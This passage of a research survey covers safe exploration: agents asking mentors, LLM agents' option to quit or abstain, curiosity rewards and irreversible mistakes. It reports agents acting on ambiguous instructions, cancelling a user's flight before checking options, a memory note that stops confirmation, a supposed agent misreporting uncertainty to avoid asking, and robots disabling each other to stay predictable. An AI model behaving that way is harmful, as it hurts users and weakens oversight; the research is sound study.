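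The proof builds on the catastrophe result. The agent never sees its payoffs, so the same guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular states. With these payoffs, the guarantee limits how much worse the agent's states can become than the mentor's. When the agent's worse actions are also counted, its total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. That regret shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The rate of asking also goes to zero.

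Both go to zero very slowly when it takes many features to describe a situation. With n features, the bounds on the average loss and the rate of asking shrink roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 3% after a million steps if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. With ten features, getting down to 10% would take 10²² steps. The researchers think starting with a set of recorded data could help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and real novelty detectors have proved unreliable at deciding when to ask.

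### Giving language models permission to quit

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, banking or file systems. Their users often leave out important details, so the problem of the vase comes up regularly. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents would act more safely if they had the option to quit.

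They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and generates situations meant to expose an agent's mistakes. The requests are harmless but incomplete. In one, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

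The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention quitting, and another only allowed the agent to quit. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. The agent was not to quit, however, if a definitely safe action was available or if it could safely find out more first. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote these instructions, so they weren't designed to suit the test.

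The detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. In the bitcoin task, an agent told only that it could quit noticed that the request was ambiguous because there were two addresses, but sent the money to the first one. With the detailed instructions, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

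The results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. GPT-5 was already the safest model, at 1.80, and reached 2.13 while quitting only 12% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B almost never quit and became slightly less safe. Even with the detailed instructions, the average across the 12 models was only 1.19, where a score of 1 means "likely unsafe".

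Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because of how the researchers defined it. Quitting a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification earned 2 points out of 3, while the average score without any mention of quitting was about 1, so an agent could quit often and lose little. That scoring is reasonable if the user is there to answer, but too generous if the task has to be finished overnight. Plaut, who supervised the project, points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be safe.

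### Whether agents in 2026 stop in time

An agent that always quits would do well on a test that contained only dangerous tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *AgentAbstain* by building 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification in the other. For example, an agent has to check that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. All the records agree in one task, but in the other a registry lists the approved version as 2025.

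An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The 17 models tested were all available by spring 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Knowing when to stop was largely unrelated to general skill at completing tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at it.

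Some agents recognised the problem too late. When a user asked them to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and only then discovered that no suitable seat was available. They reported that they couldn't complete the request, which left the user without a flight.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested a more extreme case of missing information by replacing the task description with a row of x's partway through the task and telling the models that they could either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from mid-2026, went on acting in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in simulated science experiments and 95% in an online shop. It could sometimes have guessed the task from the record of its earlier actions, which was still available, but asking would have had very little downside.

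These failures don't always come from a lack of information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents seemed to believe with what they did in text-based grid worlds. Task-relevant information was often more reliable in the agents' internal representations than in their behaviour. The agent that noticed the two bitcoin addresses and paid one of them anyway fits this pattern. A better estimate of uncertainty would help such an agent only if it changed what the agent did.

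One possible remedy is a separate controller that decides when to ask. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained one to choose between asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. It picks the option with the highest estimated value of

chance of success − λ × cost of interaction − η × chance of a critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Ordinary records don't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The researchers therefore copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each available option in its own copy, and let the agent finish the task.

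Asking once gave little protection in these trials. Critical errors followed about 4% of the time, whether the agent had just asked a question or taken an irreversible action. The situations differed, since irreversible actions were available at only about a fifth of the decision points. But an agent that asks a question and then continues as before can easily make the same mistake a few steps later.

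The controller improved the average performance of three small Qwen3 models, by at most 0.0575 in the benchmark's overall score. It worked best when it handed control back after making the same choice three times in a row. The researchers didn't test the largest models, so the results provide little evidence about them.

### Scarce, slow and fallible mentors

A practical objection is that there won't be enough mentors. If a thousand agents each asked one question an hour and each question took five minutes to answer, they would need 83 people answering at any given time. If each agent asked once a day, three or four people would usually be enough. The theorems show that agents will ask less often as they learn, but most of the questions come early, when a company is putting many new agents to work at once.

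Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical if there are too many agents for each supervisor. He replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to do it. He and a colleague have also proved that, under stronger assumptions, an agent with a safe fallback can learn without a mentor when to use it.

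Mentors can also give bad answers, or the agent can apply their answers too widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that asks for confirmation before permanently deleting a user's to-do file. The user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent deletes the file and saves a note that the user prefers decisive action without confirmation. The user's answer was reasonable for one small file, but the note could later make the agent less likely to ask about something much more important. In the catastrophe theorem's terms, the agent has treated two very different situations as similar.

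A more basic difficulty is that the agent needs goals that lead it to ask for help. Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong goals would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, where developers would give the agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its true objective. The method works only if that training succeeds, so developers can't use it to check whether the training succeeded.

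### When stopping does harm

Asking takes time, and the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. A rover on level ground can park for a day and lose 5 points, but if it stops halfway up a slope of loose sand, it may slide. A surgical robot can't simply stop in the middle of an operation. Whether stopping is safe depends on the agent's current state, so an agent that keeps going until it is very unsure may no longer be able to stop safely.

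The order of actions therefore matters as much as the decision to stop. The agent that cancelled the flight was right to stop when it found no window seat, but it should have looked for one before cancelling. Looking up seats changes nothing, so it needs no permission. The agent could then have asked what to do while the user still had a flight.

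## The case for making confidence itself the goal

Every agent discussed so far has had a task, such as collecting rocks, and its uncertainty mattered because of that task. Some researchers instead reward an agent for the state of its own model, so that its whole aim is to become or stay confident. The exploration bonus uses similar measures but adds them to a task reward.

One reason to make confidence the goal is that nobody may know yet what the agent will have to do. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues argue in *Information is Power* (2021) that an agent should learn to understand and control its surroundings before it has a specific objective. A rover that has spent a month learning how its wheels grip sand, gravel and rock would be ready for many tasks. How it spends that month depends on which property of the model the designers reward.

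### Four rewards in three rooms

Suppose the rover enters a building with three rooms. One has a blank white wall. Another has a screen that turns black or white at random every second. The last has a screen that repeats a fixed sequence of eight black or white images. The rover's model includes all these facts, but not which of the 256 possible sequences the last screen repeats.

Let p(o) be the probability that the rover's model gave to an image o just before the rover saw it. The designers could reward each look in four ways:

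- **Prediction error** is −log₂ p(o), which is large when the image was unexpected.
- **Negative surprise** is log₂ p(o), the same quantity with the opposite sign.
- **Learning progress** is log₂ p_new(o) − log₂ p_old(o), the amount by which the error on the image falls once the model has learned from it.
- **Information gain** is Σ P_new(h) log₂ [P_new(h) / P_old(h)], which measures how far the look shifts the rover's beliefs P over its hypotheses h.

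The rover gives each image on the random screen a probability of ½, so the prediction error is always 1 bit. The images in the repeating sequence are just as unexpected at first, but each one rules out half of the sequences still possible. After eight looks only one sequence remains, and the rover can predict every later image.

| Reward per look, in bits | Blank wall | Random screen | Sequence, first eight looks | Sequence, afterwards |
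|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative surprise | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rover rewarded for prediction error may start at either screen, but it ends up at the random one and never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A rover rewarded for negative surprise goes straight to the wall and stays there, which is usually called the dark-room problem. It could learn the sequence on the other screen and then predict it perfectly, but it would incur 8 bits of surprise while learning and then earn no more reward than at the wall. Developers use roughly the same negative-surprise reward when they train language models to be confident in their own answers.

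If the rover is rewarded for learning progress or information gain, it watches the sequence for eight seconds. After that, nothing in the building gives it any more reward, so it moves on to wherever it can still learn something.

The example favors both rewards because the rover already knew that one screen was random. If it had to learn this, the random screen would provide some information at first, as the coin did, and the amount would shrink towards zero. Real agents also have to estimate learning progress and information gain with neural networks, and these estimates can be wrong.

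### Curious agents and random noise

*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) tested several of these rewards in a simulated building with five rooms. One room held an object that stayed still during each attempt but moved to a new position between attempts. Another held an object that jumped to a random position at every step. Each attempt lasted 400 steps, and the agent could see only the cells around it.

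The agent rewarded for prediction error had the jumping object in view for 158 steps on average and almost never saw the still one. The agent rewarded for learning progress didn't get stuck on the jumping object, but it saw the still object for only 27 steps and the jumping one for 23. An agent that moved at random saw the still object for 14 steps and the jumping one for 25. The researchers measured progress by comparing the network with a copy of itself from at most two updates earlier, which left very little progress to measure and may explain the weak result.

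Their own reward, NDIGO, looks further ahead. It compares two predictions of what the agent will see a few steps from now, one made without the latest observation and one made with it:

reward = error without the latest observation − error with it

The jumping object's current position doesn't help predict its later position, so both errors are large and they cancel. One glimpse of the still object shows where it will be for the rest of the attempt. With predictions four steps ahead, the agent had the still object in view for 300 steps and the jumping one for about 1.

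An object that drifted at random, one cell at a time, was harder to ignore. Its current position helps predict its next one, so an agent that looked one or two steps ahead followed it for about 350 steps and almost never saw the still object. Looking four steps ahead solved this problem. But in a larger maze, only the agents that looked one or two steps ahead reached the last room. The best number of steps to look ahead therefore depends on the kind of noise and on the layout, and a curious agent knows neither beforehand.

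*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration around such noise as an open problem. It proposes a new version of the learning-progress reward, partly because experiments suggest that people track their own learning progress as they explore.

### A robot arm that sets its own tests

In *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots*, Ngo, Luciw and colleagues (2013) gave a Katana robot arm four coloured blocks and no task. The robot could pick up a block and place it on the table or on other blocks, and an overhead camera showed whether the block stayed put. A separate predictor for each tower height estimated whether a block would be stable in a given position.

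A predictor's output m runs from −1 for a certain fall to 1 for a certain success, so the estimated chance of success is (1 + m)/2. The predictor also has a margin of uncertainty, χ. The robot tests a placement if

χ > |m| and χ > θ

where θ is a small threshold, 0.1 on the real arm. Suppose χ is 0.5. If m is 0.3, the plausible range runs from −0.2 to 0.8. The robot can't tell whether the block is more likely to stay or fall, so it tries the placement. If m is 0.6, the range is just as wide, but all of it is above zero. The robot already knows that the block will probably stay, so it doesn't bother.

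The threshold θ keeps the robot from repeatedly testing placements whose outcomes are mostly random. If m is 0.05 and χ has shrunk to 0.08, the robot still can't determine which outcome is more likely, but it has learned that the outcomes are nearly equally likely, so it stops testing.

When no available placement is worth testing, the robot simulates moving the blocks until it finds an arrangement that would allow a useful test, then makes reaching that arrangement its goal. To find out how a block sits on a tower of two, for example, it first has to build the tower. The robot therefore learned to stack blocks, although nobody rewarded it for stacking.

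In a simulation with eight blocks, Ngo and colleagues compared this method with random placement and with an agent rewarded for the margin χ itself. Random placement eventually produced the most accurate predictors for the two lowest heights but did much worse at greater heights, because tall towers seldom arise by chance. The agent rewarded for χ did better than random placement but worse than the full method. Only the full method took into account that a wide margin isn't worth reducing if the robot can already predict the outcome.

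After 30 placements, the real arm had learned a useful model of which positions were stable. If a robot with this model is given an awkward arrangement and told to build a tower quickly, it starts again from a single block because the existing stack of two would probably fall. Simulated towers collapsed regularly during learning, but the only loss was the time needed to rebuild them. The test rule doesn't factor in what a fall would break, so it would be the same for wine glasses.

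### Keeping a changing world predictable

An agent that avoids surprise is drawn to a blank wall only because the wall stays blank. Most surroundings change whether or not the agent acts. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) argues that such an agent has to act to keep its situation familiar, much as living things maintain an orderly niche. The agent in the paper learns which situations it has usually been in and prefers actions that lead back to similar ones. In Tetris, for example, the blocks pile up into new shapes unless the player clears rows. With no reward except predictability, the agent learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling.

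This can fail when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because it can avoid surprise by looking away. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore reward predictability in the agent's beliefs about the whole situation, including what is out of sight. In their example, an agent is near a wandering goat. Once the goat is out of view, the agent grows less sure where the goat is. The agent can look for it, but the goat will wander off again, so building a fence around it is a better solution.

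The reward is

Σ q(z) [log q̄(z) − log q(z)]

where q is the agent's current belief about the hidden situation z, and q̄ is the average of its beliefs since the attempt began. The reward is never positive. It reaches its maximum of zero when the current belief matches that average, which is easiest to achieve if the situation stops changing. A simpler reward for certainty would use only Σ q(z) log q(z). That would give the agent a reason to find the goat but no reason to object to changes it could predict.

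In one test by Rhinehart and colleagues, the agent could stay in an empty room or enter a busy one, where it could tag moving particles to stop them permanently. They also report results from a version of Doom in which monsters approach from all sides.

| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles in view | Monsters killed in Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable beliefs about the whole situation | 95% | 66% | 28.2 |
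| Certainty alone | 6% | 1% | 7.2 |
| Predictable observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 27% | 7.6 |
| Information gain about the current situation | 0% | 55% | 0.2 |
| None (random actions) | 61% | 28% | 14.2 |

The agent rewarded for predictable beliefs killed as many monsters as one trained on the game's score, which killed 28.0. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room and did worse than an agent acting at random. Rewarding certainty alone also worked poorly, even though in theory it should have sent the agent to look for the particles. The information-seeking agent found the particles and watched them without stopping any. In Doom, it turned until a nearby monster was in view and kept it there, because the monster's movements were a steady source of information.

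The successful agent also needed curiosity. An agent has no reason to build a fence against a goat that its model doesn't include, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate policy to go wherever the predictions of an ensemble of models disagreed. The model learned about moving objects from the data this policy collected. The main policy, which was trained to make its surroundings predictable, could respond to those objects only after the model had learned about them.

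This kind of control can also be dangerous. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, because a disabled robot is easy to predict. An agent might do the same to living things unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also describes action as avoiding surprise, but it builds the agent's preferences into what counts as surprising. The agent has a probability distribution over outcomes in which the outcomes it wants are the most probable. Hunger is then surprising, and so is an empty room if the agent wants food.

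An active-inference agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which in its simplest form means the policy with the highest total of

average log-probability of outcomes under the preferences + expected information gain

The preference term rewards getting what the agent wants, and the other term rewards learning. Both use the same units, so the formula needs no separate weight such as the λ in an exploration bonus. The balance between them depends on how strong the preferences are.

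Suppose again that route A is worth exactly 5 points, route B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and a single drive reveals which. That drive yields 1 bit of information, while driving route A yields none. If each point adds c bits to an outcome's log-probability under the preferences, the rover compares

route A: 5c

route B: 4c + 1

With c = 0.5, the scores are 2.5 and 3, so the rover tries route B. With c = 2, they are 10 and 9, so it takes route A. The designers still chose how much the rover explores by deciding how strongly it should prefer one outcome to another.

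The bit is worth the same whether the rover has two days left or a hundred, because information gain measures how much the rover learns, not whether it will have time to use the knowledge. When only points counted, trying route B was worthwhile with a hundred days left but not with two.

In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019), Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues simulated a rat in a maze with two arms. The safe arm always held a small reward, and the risky arm held either a large reward or nothing. They set the rat's preferences, on a natural-log scale, at 4 for the large reward, 2 for the small one and −2 for nothing. A risky arm known to hold the large reward half the time is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, less than the safe arm's 2. If it is known to hold the large reward 75% of the time, it is worth 2.5.

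The rat didn't know these odds at the start. In a run where the risky arm paid off half the time, it mostly chose that arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. In a run where the risky arm paid off 75% of the time, it explored for about as long but then stayed with the risky arm. When the researchers removed the information term and most of the randomness in the rat's choices, it never discovered that the 75% arm was better. With more randomness, it eventually found this out by chance.

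In another version, the odds changed from trial to trial and the rat could check a cue before choosing, which it did every time. The theory covers both learning how the world works and finding out what situation the agent is in now. Checking a cue can be a much safer way to learn than trying the risky arm.

### Where the information-seeking term comes from

Adding information gain to preferences can look arbitrary, since one could add almost anything to a reward. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, looked for a more basic aim from which it would follow. They start with two distributions over future observations, p for what the agent predicts and p̃ for what it wants, and compare two things that "achieving its goals" could mean:

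- Under an **evidence objective**, the agent maximises the average of log p̃(o).
- Under a **divergence objective**, the agent makes p as similar to p̃ as possible by minimising the average of log p(o) − log p̃(o).

Suppose a rover's preferences assign 90% probability to red rocks and 10% to grey ones. With an evidence objective, it brings back a red rock every day, because red is the outcome it prefers most. With a divergence objective, it brings back red rocks on 90% of days and grey ones on 10%. People sometimes follow the second pattern in experiments. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, they often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it.

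Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

average log p̃(o) + entropy of the predicted observations

where entropy measures how varied the observations will be. If the observations depend on hidden facts about the world, their entropy splits into two parts:

entropy = average noise once the facts are known + expected information gain about the facts

This is the counterpart of the rule that divides variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. An objective of matching an agent's future to a broad range of preferred outcomes therefore rewards seeking information. An evidence objective has no term that does this. According to Millidge and colleagues, most reinforcement learning objectives are evidence objectives, which is why agents trained on them usually explore only by acting randomly.

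The split also shows a drawback of the divergence objective, which can reward noise because noise adds to entropy just as information does. An agent that preferred varied observations could get some of them from a random screen. Expected free energy keeps the information gain and, if the agent's beliefs are exact, leaves out the noise. It therefore differs from both objectives, and Millidge and colleagues show that it is a mathematical bound on them only under certain conditions. Expected free energy turns into the evidence objective as the agent runs out of things to learn.

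This analysis explains how an agent could want information for its own sake, but it doesn't show that an agent needs to want it to explore well. The optimal dual controller optimizes only for reward, yet it still gathers information that will improve its later decisions. Computing that controller is usually infeasible, so information gain may be more useful as a substitute for it than as a goal in its own right.

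### Curiosity and competence

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares information gain with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. If three actions each lead with certainty to a different place, the agent's choice determines the result and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the agent is on ice so slippery that it slides at random regardless of which action it takes, its empowerment is zero.

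The researchers placed agents in a grid with walls, patches of slippery ice and lava that ended the attempt. They gave the agents no task and ran each one for 10,000 steps. The agent seeking information discovered the most new states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to predict its movements there more precisely, and slipped into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it learned that it lacked control there, and discovered more states per death.

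Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents based on DreamerV3, which learn a model of their environment from images. Combining the rewards helped less with these agents. In a harmless environment where walls moved at random, the information-seeking agent watched the walls and seldom reached the goal. The researchers measured information gain as the difference between the model's prediction before an observation and its inference afterward. Randomly moving walls keep this difference large even if the model learns nothing, so in practice the measure behaved much like prediction error.

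A broader comparison comes from Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025). They tested six rewards in randomly generated mazes of 100 states:

- novelty, which is higher for states the agent has seldom visited,
- surprise, the same as prediction error,
- information gain,
- empowerment, estimated from what the agent has learned so far,
- a combination of surprise and variety in the agent's own actions, and
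- a reward for rarely visited states and for the bottlenecks that lead to isolated regions.

Some mazes had a room where moves were partly random. Others had a "sink" room that was easy to enter by accident from many places, or a "source" with exits to many places. The researchers measured how quickly an agent visited every state, how accurate its model became and how evenly it spread its visits.

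Across 135 types of maze, information gain was generally best for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An agent that sought an equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures. But the ranking changed with the layout. In mazes with a sink, agents seeking information or surprise tried every action and kept falling into it, while novelty-seeking agents discovered states faster.

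Once they had learned enough, surprise-seeking agents spent much of their time in the random room. For information-seeking agents, the reward faded to zero everywhere, so their choices became random. Yet surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the researchers moved an agent around at random. Two rewards that are almost the same early in learning can therefore lead to very different behaviour later.

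Empowerment did badly on every measure. In a state the agent has never visited, its model makes the same vague prediction for every action, so its choices there seem to make no difference and the estimated empowerment is zero. The agent therefore stayed in familiar areas. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it a correct model of the maze, it moved to the source room, which offered the most options. Empowerment seems useful for choosing where to be once the agent understands its world, but it gives the agent little reason to learn about that world.

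### Putting a price on harm

None of the pure curiosity rewards contains a term for damage. In the lava grid, the information-seeking agent could die repeatedly because it always got another attempt and kept what it had learned, whereas a real rover would have stopped learning the first time it was destroyed.

The possibility of a disaster can even make an action more attractive to a curious agent. Suppose there is now a 10% chance that route B traps the rover for good, a 45% chance that it is worth 2, and a 45% chance that it is worth 6. Driving it still reveals which is true, but yields 1.37 bits instead of 1 because there is more to find out. The reward for information would be highest, at 1.58 bits, if all three possibilities were equally likely, with a one-in-three chance of losing the rover.

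Active inference can prevent this, but only if the preferences include the full loss from getting trapped. With c = 0.5, route A still scores 2.5. If getting trapped counts only as a day without rocks, route B scores 1.8 + 1.37 = 3.17, which is higher than before there was any danger, so the rover takes route B. If getting trapped counts as losing the 500 points that a hundred days on route A would have brought, route B's score falls to about −22 and the rover stays away. Any penalty above about 13 points would keep it away.

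Alternatively, designers can set a limit on harm and let the agent be curious within it, as ActSafe does in its opening phase. The robot arm could do the same with wine glasses by testing only placements whose worst plausible outcome is harmless.

An agent that seeks predictability seldom experiments, so it needs less protection from its own experiments. It would probably avoid route B, along with every other unfamiliar route, including the good ones. Empowerment has a similar weakness. A trapped rover has no choices left, so a rover that valued its options would avoid known traps without a penalty for them. But it would avoid ground it has never driven on just as firmly, because the estimated empowerment there is also zero.

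## Whether mistakes can be undone

Researchers disagree about what the rover should do largely because they make different assumptions about what happens if a drive goes wrong. Suppose a rover earns 5 points per step and can try a new route once. The trial has a 0.3 probability of finding a route that earns 1 more point per step and a 0.1 probability of going wrong. Otherwise it changes nothing.

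If a mistake loses a fixed 20 points, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and the expected gain is 0.3 points per remaining step, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 7 steps remain. If a mistake ends all future reward, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per remaining step. This is more than the expected gain however many steps remain, so the trial is never worthwhile.

| Steps remaining | Average result if going wrong costs 20 | Average result if going wrong ends all reward |
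|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| 100 | +28 | −20 |
| 1,000 | +298 | −200 |

The rover would lose 20 points during four steps of repairs, so the two cases differ only in whether the repairs ever end. A longer working life makes the trial more attractive if they do. With endless repairs, the number of steps cancels out, and the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 6%. Permanent damage can still be worth risking if it is small. If a fault took 2 points from the rover at every later step, the trial would be worthwhile because the expected loss would be 0.2 points per step.

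The regret theorems for optimism assume losses like the fixed 20 points, while the main arguments for caution and for asking a mentor concern losses that never end. An agent that seeks only information would run the trial in both cases.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

The rover illustration assumes that the probabilities are known. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show how little an agent can guarantee without such knowledge. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

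Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one good and one bad, without knowing which is which, and can't go back after its first choice. An agent that always picks the same action does perfectly in one version of this problem and as badly as possible in the version with the actions swapped. Choosing at random fails half the time. Optimism and pessimism don't help, because both actions have the same best and worst plausible outcomes. Experimenting doesn't help either, because the first try is final. A guarantee of low regret therefore requires a further assumption, such as recoverable errors, prior knowledge of what is safe, or access to a mentor.

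In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a milder problem, in which the agent can survive some losses. It starts with a small budget and repeatedly chooses among options that each add or subtract up to 1 point. If the budget runs out, the agent must stop for good. Their examples are an investor who can go broke and a medical trial that must end if too many patients do badly. They prove that for any policy, there is a set of options for which another policy would earn more, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No policy can therefore match the regret guarantee of the upper confidence bound.

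They look instead for a policy that no other policy can beat in one case without doing worse in another. Their solution is to play safe while the budget is small and explore later. Suppose option A gains a point 60% of the time and loses one 30% of the time, while option B gains a point 20% of the time and loses one 5% of the time. Option A earns twice as much on average. But an agent that starts with 1 point and always chooses A has a 50% chance of eventually running out of points, compared with 25% for B. With 10 points saved, the risk from A is about 0.1%. The agent should therefore begin with B and switch to A once it has enough points to survive a run of losses.

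### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen and colleagues, who designed the agent Mentee, asked what happens to an agent with a seemingly modest goal called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, this requires that in every environment a computer program could describe, with probability 1,

V*(history) − V(history) → 0

as time goes on. Here V is the future reward the agent can expect after a given history, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. V* is the most that any policy could expect after the same history. A weaker form requires only that the average of this gap over time tends to zero.

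Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, because an agent in a trap need only do as well as is possible from inside it. It is still hard to satisfy, because the agent must do so in every computable environment.

Suppose a rover has pressed a button 50 times without any benefit. In some computable environment, everything so far would have happened the same way, but the next press brings maximal reward forever. If the rover never pressed the button again, it would fall short of the optimum forever in that environment, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of presses.

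The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, a result Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. Its proof is a mirror image of Cohen and Hutter's proof about pessimism, which used a copy of the world where reward drops to zero forever after some new event.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea by jumping, and repeat the test if it survived.

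The lemma depends on the No Heaven assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Without it, an agent might already be receiving almost the maximum reward and could ignore imaginary paradises because they would offer almost nothing extra. The assumption still lets the agent receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time. The asymptotically optimal agents designed by then try everything even where the assumption fails.

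The rest of the proof is short. Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, and opportunities to take it keep recurring. The probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which tends to zero. With ε = 0.001, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an agent able to do much in the real world will also be able to destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals have to treat even pens as dangerous. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a chess program, which can't destroy itself and doesn't need to be able to. The theorem also covers any other event, good or bad, so the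 agent eventually either causes that event or loses the chance to.

### Agents with more modest aims

The theorem describes what happens in the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of how soon an agent will be destroyed, so a rover on a hundred-day mission might finish unharmed. It also applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. An agent that treats some possibilities as too unlikely to be worth testing can stop exploring.

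Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring because it maximises expected reward under its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is only about 1%. Another attempt would lose about 0.05 on average and gain at most 0.005, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss a permanent improvement, but the theorem no longer implies that it will be destroyed.

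In an online discussion of *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to use agents of this kind. Cohen replied that their behaviour depends on their prior (the beliefs they start with) and that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) add that such an agent's prior may lead it away from traps or into them. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that starts out slightly in favour of the wrong action will take it.

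The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in the same discussion that some exploration can be safe. An agent with a good model can explore where it is unsure of the benefit but confident that nothing permanently bad will happen. Shah often tries new foods, unsure whether they will taste good but quite confident that they aren't poisonous. SafeOpt explores similarly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent that explores only where it expects no lasting harm isn't trying everything. The agent's safety depends on whether its confidence about harm is justified.

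Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent has little reason to explore because it estimates that its reward is already close to the maximum. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially treats rewards as low as some large negative number −L as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent is certain of getting 0.5 at every step. It would reject a scheme that would otherwise bring the maximum reward of 1 if the scheme had more than a 0.5% chance of bringing −99. Like Mentee, it leaves exploration to mentors.

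### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can learn safely if it has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each round, the agent sees a list of n numbers describing the situation. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it has already learned. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

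The researchers assume that

- committing is worthwhile for the most familiar input, which they place at the origin, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is,
- the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, and
- the agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

Caution is provably necessary, because one incautious step can make expected regret infinite. Suppose committing is worth 1 − L × distance, where the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the input, then has infinite expected loss. The same holds if it commits with some fixed probability, or if it first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Standard bandit algorithms begin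 by trying every action at least once, so the result applies to them.

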